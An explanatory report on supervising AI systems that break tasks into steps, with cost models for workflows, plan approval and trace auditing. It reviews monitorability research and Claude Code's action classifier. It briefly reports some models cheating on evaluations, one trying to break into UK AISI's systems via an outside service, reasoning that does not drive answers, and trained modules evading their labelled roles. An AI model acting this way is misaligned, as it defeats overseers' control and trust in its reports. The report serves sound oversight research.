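*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broader study from OpenAI, reported more encouraging results. It compared models in 24 test environments and found most of them fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce what the monitor could detect. At the same level of performance, a smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one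 that reasoned briefly, but it used more computation.

These tests mostly measure whether a monitor can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour. A reviewer of the drug review also needs to know whether the steps in the text produced the answer. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they often didn't. The models that Somov and colleagues tested frequently ignored changes to their own intermediate results. Kim, Wang and colleagues rewarded a chess model only for its final move, and it often chose a move other than the one it had rated highest.

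The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined whether this kind of checking will still work as AI advances. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. According to UK AISI's introduction, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report draws on interviews with 25 experts.

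### Checking after the fact

A record of what a system did is stronger evidence than the system's own explanation. If software logs every tool call, the log shows which of the 40 papers the system opened. If those tools were the only way to reach a paper and the system never opened it, the system can't have read it. But opening a paper doesn't prove that the system read it, because it can open a paper and then ignore it.

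A statistician could also test for a structure error without relying on the trace, by adding a second report of a trial already among the papers and running the review again. The pooled estimate and its interval should stay the same. If the interval consistently narrows over several runs, the system is probably counting the trial twice, even if its reasoning describes a careful search for duplicates. The test works for a searched program, a swarm or a single model, but it finds only the fault that the statistician thought to test for.

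Reviewers can estimate how often faults occur by reading a random sample of past runs. If they examine 300 drug reviews and find no structure errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they notice only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2%. This limit applies only to the same model and similar questions. A program found by search uses the same structure for every question, so reviewers can examine that structure once, but a trained orchestrator may divide a later review in a way that nobody has seen.

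Automatic monitors can read far more runs than people can, but they miss some problems. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, refined it several times and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. In one case, the institute had accidentally set a test of hacking skills that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service on the open internet. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but the security alert came only after the model had run the code.

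## How much human effort does each source cost?

Supervising these systems takes four kinds of human work: writing and maintaining a structure, reviewing plans, auditing traces, and repairing damage from uncaught failures. Engineers do most of the work on a workflow before the first run. Approving plans takes time on every run. With learned structure, most of the work comes after the runs, and the supervisor can choose how many traces to audit.

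### Counting the minutes

Suppose a hospital expects to run its drug review *N* times, on a different drug each time. Engineers would spend *A* minutes writing a workflow and *a* minutes per run looking after it. A doctor would spend *p* minutes approving each plan. An auditor would read a fraction *q* of the learned runs, at *t* minutes each. The total human time is

- *A* + *aN* for the engineered workflow,
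- *pN* for plan approval,
- *qtN* for audited learned structure.

This example uses illustrative values of *A* = 2,400 minutes (one person's 40-hour week), *a* = 0.5 minutes, *p* = 5 minutes, *q* = 0.1 and *t* = 30 minutes. The workflow and plan approval take the same human time when *N* = 2,400/(5 − 0.5), or about 533 runs, and the workflow takes less after that. Auditing averages 3 minutes a run, so the workflow takes less time than auditing only after 960 runs. For 100 runs, the workflow takes about 41 hours, approval 8 and auditing 5. For 10,000 runs, the workflow takes 123 hours, approval 833 and auditing 500.

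Auditing takes less time than approval here because the auditor reads only 10% of the runs. With these inputs, reading a run takes 30 minutes and approving its plan takes five, so auditing takes more time overall once the auditor reads more than one run in six.

The formulas leave out the human effort of training the model, such as labeling steps for OpenAI's mathematics reward model. A developer does this work once for all users. A hospital that trained its own model would have to add that effort as a fixed term, like *A*.

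### Missed failures and changing tasks

Let *f* be the share of runs with a failure that nobody catches, and *L* the minutes needed to repair the damage. Missed failures add *fL* minutes to the average run. If the tasks change and engineers have to rewrite the workflow *k* times, at *R* minutes each, the rewrites add another *kR*/*N* minutes per run.

Suppose 4% of runs fail when a model chooses the structure and nobody reviews it. A doctor who reads every plan prevents half of these failures, which leaves 2%. An auditor who reads a tenth of the runs and finds half of the failures in them leaves 3.8%. The workflow fails in 1% of runs because engineers tested it beforehand, and each rewrite takes 20 hours. These numbers are also invented, and they ignore the time spent fixing faults that someone catches.

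| Minutes per run, over 1,000 runs | Workflow | Plan approval | Learned, 10% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, reviewing and auditing only | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Adding missed failures that take five hours each to repair | 5.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Adding nine rewrites as well | 16.7 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Nine rewrites, but missed failures take only 15 minutes each | 13.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

The workflow takes the least human effort in the first two rows, approval in the third and auditing in the last. If tasks keep changing, the workflow may never save as much time as people spend rewriting it. Leaving missed failures aside, a 20-hour rewrite takes less time than the reviews it replaces only if the new version lasts at least 267 runs.

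Random audits do little to directly reduce the time lost to missed failures. In this example, they lower the failure rate from 4% to 3.8%, which saves 0.6 minutes per run but takes 3 minutes. They are worthwhile only if people use the findings, for example to decide whether the system is reliable enough to keep, or to add a check that prevents the same failure in later runs.

### Measured times for writing and maintenance

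No one seems to have published a measurement of how long engineers take to write and test a workflow like the drug review. The closest figures come from related work and vary enormously.

Experts took about seven hours to build a formal model of a procedural skill by hand, according to *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026). That included reading the teaching materials, getting at least two peer reviews and responding to them. If the drug review workflow took only seven hours to write, it would take less total human time than plan approval after 93 runs rather than 533. But the workflow may take longer to write, because running software needs testing that a written model of a skill doesn't.

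*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a much costlier case from before language models were common in such work. It reports an interview with a manager whose company had automated invoice processing with software that follows fixed scripts. The company signed a $150,000 contract and waited more than 12 months for the system to go live. The system was 60% accurate at first and took another six months to reach 95%. Five people working with it could then do what had previously taken 20.

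Because a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, the company also assigned two full-time employees to monitor the system, fix it and add new invoice formats. At 40 hours a week each, they work a total of 4,800 minutes a week. That would average out to the model's half a minute per run only if the system handled 9,600 invoices a week. The company decided not to automate other workflows this way, even though the system had saved labour on invoices.

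The effort of building a fixed workflow is easier to recover when its runs are very similar. *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (2026) describes an automotive project that generated 192 programming interfaces. The automated workflow took 6.6 minutes per interface, about 5.1 hours less than the usual process, saving 979 hours in total. That total is 192 times 5.1 hours, so it doesn't subtract the time spent building the workflow.

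In the same project, when engineers resolved the cases that the system had flagged as ambiguous, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose from 93.7% to 97.2%. This took 2.5 more hours per interface, or 480 hours in all, which the paper describes as hard to justify. A hospital might consider the extra time justified for a drug review, where an error could affect patients.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, also concludes that human authorship scales poorly. It adds that human-written skills are reliable and that companies can more easily validate them and assign responsibility for them. The cost model doesn't include accountability, which a hospital may value more than the engineers' time.

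### Measured times for review and audit

Five minutes is probably too little for a careful review of a substantial plan. Felder and colleagues measured 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan mode and 18 minutes with their review tool, Waypoint. If *p* were 8.2 minutes, the workflow would begin to take less total human effort than approval after 312 runs, and if *p* were 18 minutes, after 137. Both measurements include waiting for the agent to revise the plan, so they overstate the developers' own effort.

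The longer reviews may have been worth the time. Developers using Waypoint added 33 requirements that the researchers could later trace, and the agents carried out 31 of them. In the ordinary mode, developers added 18 and the agents carried out 11. Rushing a review can also waste more time than it saves. One engineer told Felder and colleagues that reading a skipped section of a plan would have saved 30 minutes during deployment, as much time as six five-minute reviews.

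The assumed 30 minutes per audit matches a measured time, but only for a single reading. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 agent traces. They took an average of 30 minutes per trace for GAIA research tasks and 40 minutes for software repair. Four rounds of verification then added 20 minutes each, for totals of about 110 and 120 minutes. If every audit took 110 minutes, auditing a tenth of the runs would take 11 minutes per run, averaged over all runs, which is more than twice as long as approving every plan.

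The annotators did not check facts outside the trace. An auditor of the drug review would also have to open some of the papers, because a trace can show which number the model extracted but not whether it was the right one.

Longer traces are impractical to read in full even once. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Reading one would take more than three hours, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 point out likely errors, and people then checked each suggested error against the trace.

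*Failure as a Process* (2026) used the same model to draft annotations for 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. Two people then reviewed each complete run and settled the labels. Reviewing mainly the passages a model has flagged saves more time, but makes the reviewer more likely to miss errors that the model missed.

Checking only the final answer takes much less time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged answers from Magentic-UI, half of which were wrong. They could consult the trace and the web, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. With the standard display, they took 3.9 minutes per answer and judged 73% correctly. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took 3.7 minutes and judged 77% correctly, a difference too small to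 mean much with 12 people.

The new display helped people find errors faster, cutting the average time to correctly reject an answer from 4.5 minutes to 3.8. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Many participants also did the task themselves to check the answer, so the agent may have saved them little work.

An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't have the five-minute limit, and people took 6.5 to 8.7 minutes on average, depending on the display, including time spent thinking aloud. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A doctor could make the same mistake with the drug review by checking that the trace includes a search for duplicate reports without checking what the search found.

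### What an overseer model costs

An overseer model replaces some of this human time with computation, but how much computation is hard to establish. Anthropic limits the computation Claude Code's action classifier uses by running it only on actions that could do real damage. Reading files and editing them inside the project don't trigger it. For other actions, the classifier first produces a single token, to block or allow. It reasons at length only if that token is to block, which happened for 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on ordinary work. This second stage can reuse nearly all of the computation the first stage used to read the transcript.

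Anthropic describes the overhead as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call" and has stopped charging many subscribers for it. It doesn't give a token count or a price. Reviewing a plan could cost more, since the overseer might need to read the papers or the code to judge whether the plan suits them. There seem to be no comparable cost figures for models that review whole plans in everyday use.

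In Claude Code, people still have to approve actions manually after the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, and companies have to tell the classifier which outside services they trust. This may take less time than maintaining permissions by hand. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, describes the earlier routine of curating lists of approved commands as tedious.

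### From approving to watching

The cost model assumes that approval takes a fixed amount of human effort per run, but people change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

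Experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

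Watching can take less time than approving, because one person can supervise several agents at once. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Someone then had to decide whether to accept them, so some of the supervision had been postponed.

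The interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one, but users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could rise as people turn approvals off, even if they notice no more problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The study can't show whether they read those turns and found nothing wrong or were doing something else.

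Other explanations fit the data too. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. In a sample of interruptions, users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

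The agent also decides when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This can save a supervisor time, but only when the model detects its own uncertainty, which it may not do if, for example, it assumes that 40 papers describe 40 separate trials.

People make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model that read the sessions classified about 70% of planning decisions as the user's, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

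Experts also accomplish more with each minute of their time. Prompts from people who seemed to be experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 28 to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher, compared with 15% of novice sessions. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work but could not rule out every other difference between these users. If the pattern holds for plan review, five minutes from a statistician could be much more useful than five minutes from someone new to systematic reviews, and *p* does not account for that difference.

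### When reading less is not a saving

Suppose the doctor gets tired of reading plans and starts approving them after a one-minute glance that catches nothing. In the earlier example, where each failure takes five hours to repair, careful approval took 5 minutes of reading and 6 minutes of repairs per run. With the glance, reading drops to 1 minute but repairs rise to 12. The doctor's timesheet shows 4 minutes saved, but the total rises from 11 minutes to 13. With no review at all, the total would be 12 minutes, one less than with the glance.

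The extra work may also fall on someone else. A doctor who saves four minutes on a plan may never hear about the five hours a statistician spends correcting the published answer. If nobody discovers the error, nobody records any repair time, and the arrangement looks better than it is.

Routine approval can encourage this kind of inattention. One developer told Felder and colleagues that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers caught fewer of the dangerous ones as the session went on. Anthropic also reports that users begin 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

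Reading less saves effort overall if the faults have become rarer or something else catches them. If only 0.5% of unreviewed plans led to failure, reviewing each one for five minutes would prevent an average of 0.75 minutes of repairs per plan, and the doctor would do better to spend the time elsewhere. To know whether either condition holds, the hospital has to measure the failures that get through, for example by having a second, more careful reader check a random sample of approved runs.

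Anthropic has some evidence that human effort fell among its own staff. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic used Claude to judge which sessions succeeded, so the measured success rate depends on how well Claude detects failures.

The evidence that the classifier reduces harm is less clear. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves. An engineer at Gusto, another company in Vorwerck's article, goes back to checking every action when working on live infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious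 harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier did.

Software developers can also watch an agent with less effort than most people, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to watching may be slower in fields such as medicine, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it. A doctor watching the blood-pressure review would still have to read the papers to know whether two of them reported the same trial.

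## Can the three sources be combined?

A hospital could combine all three sources in the structure of its drug review. Engineers could write a rule that the system links duplicate reports before it pools any results, a doctor could approve the other steps, and training could settle how the system reads each paper. Each part would have only the guarantee that its source provides. The rule would hold on every run, the doctor's approval would cover one plan, and nobody would have checked how the system reads the papers.

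Developers have built or proposed several combinations like this:

| Combination | What people fix | What an overseer approves | What training or search decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human outline, learned contents | The stages and their order | Nothing, unless engineers add a check | What happens inside each stage |
| Human division, learned imitation | How to divide the training questions | Nothing | How the finished model reaches an answer |
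| Stored plans | Usually nothing | A plan for one task, or nothing | What the plans contain and, often, which one to reuse |
| Separate roles | Who proposes, judges and executes | Each plan | How each role does its job |

### An outline with learned contents

Reinforcement learning researchers tried this combination long before language models existed. In *hierarchies of abstract machines*, which Ron Parr and Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, a person writes the high-level behaviour as a kind of flow chart, and training fills in the details. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) asked people for much less in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*. A *policy sketch* is a list of named subtasks in order, such as "get wood" and then "use workbench", and nobody tells the learner what the names mean.

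Each name has its own small neural network, which selects moves in a simple crafting game until it ends its turn. The network for the next name then takes over. The networks start out random, and the system earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. The names gain meaning because tasks share them. Making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so training strengthens the behavior in the "get wood" network that helps with both.

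The trained system completed 89% of the crafting tasks, compared with 49% for a single network that received the sketch as input. When Andreas and colleagues supplied sketches for two new four-step tasks and allowed no practice, the separate networks completed 77% and the single network 1%. This suggests that the networks had learned to do roughly what their names describe, because a trick that worked in only one task would be little use in a new sequence. But the method doesn't guarantee that they do. Software ensures that the "get wood" network runs first, yet that network could stop immediately and the next one could collect the wood, as long as the system still received the reward.

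DSPy, which searches for better prompts inside a human-written pipeline, combines the same two sources for language models. Such a search can leave some steps serving no useful purpose. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes tuning the prompts of a small model that served as planner, critic and executor in a fixed team. The search kept a change only if it raised the score on validation questions. It produced about 420 characters of instructions for the executor and none for the other two roles. The planner still ran 537 times but had little influence on the team's actions.

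Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained more of the structure but kept a human-written loop around it. In each round, an orchestrator names a milestone, an intermediate goal such as identifying the distinct trials. It then plans only that milestone, listing the subtasks, their dependencies and the model for each. Software runs the subtasks, in parallel where it can, and a model summarises the results. The orchestrator then names another milestone or gives its answer. Training shapes the milestones and plans, while the models that do the subtasks stay frozen.

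To estimate whether a decision helped, the training software goes back to that point in a run, has the orchestrator decide again, and continues from there. The runs it compares share the same history up to the decision. One reward depends on how often a decision led to a correct final answer and how many runs support that estimate. A decision that succeeded in its only run earns 0.83, and one that succeeded in all four of its runs earns 0.996. Two smaller rewards favour low cost and well-formed plans.

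E3-Orch beat the best of 11 other methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points on all seven benchmarks. It correctly answered 20.5% of the research questions in GAIA when small models did the subtasks and 45.7% when GPT-5-mini did them, compared with 17.2% and 43.1% for the best of the other methods. It also scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as many points per token as the most efficient other method, with tokens weighted by the cost of the model that produced them.

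Removing parts of the system showed how much the human-written loop contributed. The table gives average scores, with thousands of cost-weighted tokens per task in brackets:

| Version of E3-Orch | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
| No milestones, one plan for the whole task | 46.3 (8.5) | 60.7 (6.1) | 10.3 (13.2) |
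| Independent runs instead of branching ones | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| No reward for low cost | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |

Planning one milestone at a time, a design chosen by people, helped about as much as the best training method, or more. But the orchestrator was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Fixed structure has tended to help weaker models most, so a current model might gain less.

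The loop guarantees that the orchestrator states a milestone and a plan for a reviewer to read before each batch of work, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan is sensible. The reward for well-formed plans checks that a plan has the right format, assigns each subtask to an available model, contains no circular dependencies and produces a result when it runs. With this reward, 95.4% of plans passed these checks, compared with 60.4% without it. A plan to pool 40 papers without linking duplicates would also pass. The orchestrator is instructed to set milestones that someone could verify independently, but E3-Orch has no step that verifies them. A hospital could add one by having a statistician approve the list of distinct trials before the next milestone begins.

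### A division that the model learns to do without

*Iterated amplification* uses human decomposition to train a model that may not decompose anything itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too large for a person to do or judge. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method mainly assumes that a person can divide any piece of the task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts alone.

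Suppose the question is where a particular card in a pack of 64 ends up after 12 identical shuffles. An expert who can follow only one shuffle could ask the model where the card is after six, and then where a card in that position goes after six more. Training runs four processes at once:

1. The expert answers some questions by asking subquestions. The current model answers these, the expert combines the replies, and software records every decision.
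2. A second model learns from the records to imitate the expert's choice of subquestions and way of combining the replies.
3. The imitation takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the current model's help.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

The model's answers are random at first, so it learns only what the expert can answer without help. Once it has learned this, its answers help the expert with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

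Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks. The model had to work out the result of repeated shuffles, find the value of a variable defined through a chain of others, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a connected group of points. The model learned all five almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

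A hand-written algorithm supplied those demonstrations. OpenAI had not yet tried the method with people, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide a messy task well enough, or whether a model can learn to imitate them when they do.

The human guarantee weakens at two points. In step 3, the imitation generates the subquestions, and no person has checked that division of the task. After step 4, there may be no division to check. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to solve tasks in its own way, which they consider important because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. OpenAI's book summariser, by contrast, still followed its human-written tree after training, so a reader could trace a false statement back to a passage.

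Errors can also build up from one level to the next. If every question needs two subanswers, and learning to answer directly adds an error of 0.1% at each level, the union bound limits the total error to 0.1% at the first level, 0.3% at the second and 6.3% at the sixth. A good division can include checks that catch some of these errors. In the network task, the algorithm tests whether the suggested next point is a neighbour, and reports an inconclusive result if it is not.

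*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by the model, also oversees the model itself from time to time during training. This adds some human judgement after the handover, but it doesn't restore the steps.

### Does an approval cover the next task?

Magentic-UI users approve a plan before agents carry it out, and they can also save a plan for later. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who books the same shuttle to work every day. When the task is done, a language model writes the saved plan from the whole trace, including the user's messages. The saved plan can therefore differ from the one the user approved. It might include a correction the user made halfway through or a detour the agents took. Users can read and edit the plan before reusing it.

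A user can rerun the saved plan on the original task or attach it to a new request as a guide. An optional setting makes the software search for similar past tasks and use a language model to check whether the closest plan is relevant. If it is, the orchestrator receives that plan as a hint. The orchestrator then writes a new plan for the new task, which the user can review.

If a hospital reuses a plan without another review, the old approval covers the new task only when the conditions that made the plan sound still hold. Suppose the doctor approved a plan for a drug whose trials all compared two separate groups. If a second drug has a crossover trial, the plan could mishandle it, just as the engineered workflow did. The hospital could record with the plan that it requires trials with separate groups, and have a program or a model check such conditions before each reuse.

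Reuse also changes how failures are spread. Suppose 2% of approved plans contain a fault that the approver missed. If a doctor approves a new plan for each of 100 drugs, an average of two reviews will be faulty, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. If all 100 reviews use the same plan, and a fault would affect every one of them, the average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that none is faulty and a 2% chance that all are. However, the hospital can check a reused plan much more carefully, because 100 minutes of checking spread over 100 runs adds only one minute to each.

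In *FlowBank*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) build a collection of reusable workflows by automated search, with no approval step. They noticed that a search like AFlow's keeps only the best workflow and discards others that solve questions it misses. Suppose workflow A solves 80 of 100 questions. Workflow B solves 78, all of them among A's 80, while workflow C solves only 50, including 15 that A misses. A and B together solve 80 questions, and A and C together solve 95.

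FlowBank therefore gives extra weight to questions that few workflows have solved so far. It then picks the smallest set of workflows that keeps most of the combined coverage, and trains a model to predict which one will best balance accuracy and cost on a new question. Its average score over five benchmarks was 4.26% higher, in relative terms, than the best automated baseline's and 14.92% higher than the best hand-designed baseline's.

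Engineers could read and approve every workflow in a small collection like this. But one of FlowBank's candidates is a generator that writes a new workflow for each question, so they would have to exclude it or review its output every time. Their approval also wouldn't cover the choice of workflow. If the matching model matched observational studies to a workflow for randomised trials, the system would be using an approved procedure on the wrong kind of paper.

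### Separate roles for proposing, judging and executing

Eric Drexler's *open agency model* would arrange AI systems more like an organisation than like a single agent. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose one, and other models carry it out in limited steps. The approved plan is only as good as the critics and the people who choose it, and software that locks the plan can restrict the executing models to the actions in it. If all the models learn from the same final grade, the critics are rewarded for passing a plan that games the grade. Training the planner with MONA would remove the planner's own incentive to write such a plan.

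Wu and Lu also separate some of these roles, but their purpose is to let developers replace the models that do the work without retraining the planner. The planner divides a task without information about which models are available. A separate program, the matcher, has tested each model on a fixed set of problems and reports how well the group as a whole could handle each subtask. The planner then decides whether a subtask needs one model, a debate or a reviewer, and the matcher picks the models. No person approves anything in this system, but a person could approve the division, because it is complete before any work starts.

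Giving models different roles changes what they do. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports an experiment on competition mathematics that removed the role instructions from a team of agents. All the agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 85% without them. However, the roles did not improve the first answer.

Training can undo a division of labour that instructions set up. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent planned and another reasoned, both rewarded only for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent began to return blanks or copy the planner often, leaving the planner to do most of the work. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to a detail of the training formula that favoured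 shorter conversations. Other training keeps the roles distinct. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a planning agent and a tool-using agent solved 96% of path-finding tasks after joint training, but only 6% when the researchers swapped them. The drop shows that the two agents had learned different jobs, but not that each agent's job matched its label.

All these combinations share a weakness. Training the planner or the executor on final results can change the work done under the approved labels while the labels stay the same. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest measurement. It tested a system that checked sentences such as "All the dogs are black" against pictures. For that sentence, a program used a "find" module to locate the dogs and a "filter" module to select the black ones, then compared the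 two counts. The researchers supplied correct programs and trained the modules only on whether the final answer was right. The system answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its modules' outputs scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for agreement with what people had marked in the pictures. Sometimes "find" did part of the filtering, and a flexible counting module could give the right number even when "find" had returned nonsense.

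Supervising the modules' outputs helped. Subramanian and colleagues trained "find" and "filter" on labelled pictures, used a simpler counting module, and hid the parts of the sentence that a module didn't need. Agreement rose to 0.47, but accuracy fell to 68.7%. In a similar system for questions about text, supervising some of the outputs made the modules behave more as intended, with no loss of accuracy. For the drug review, this would mean comparing the linking step's list of trials with a statistician's, as well as grading the final answer.
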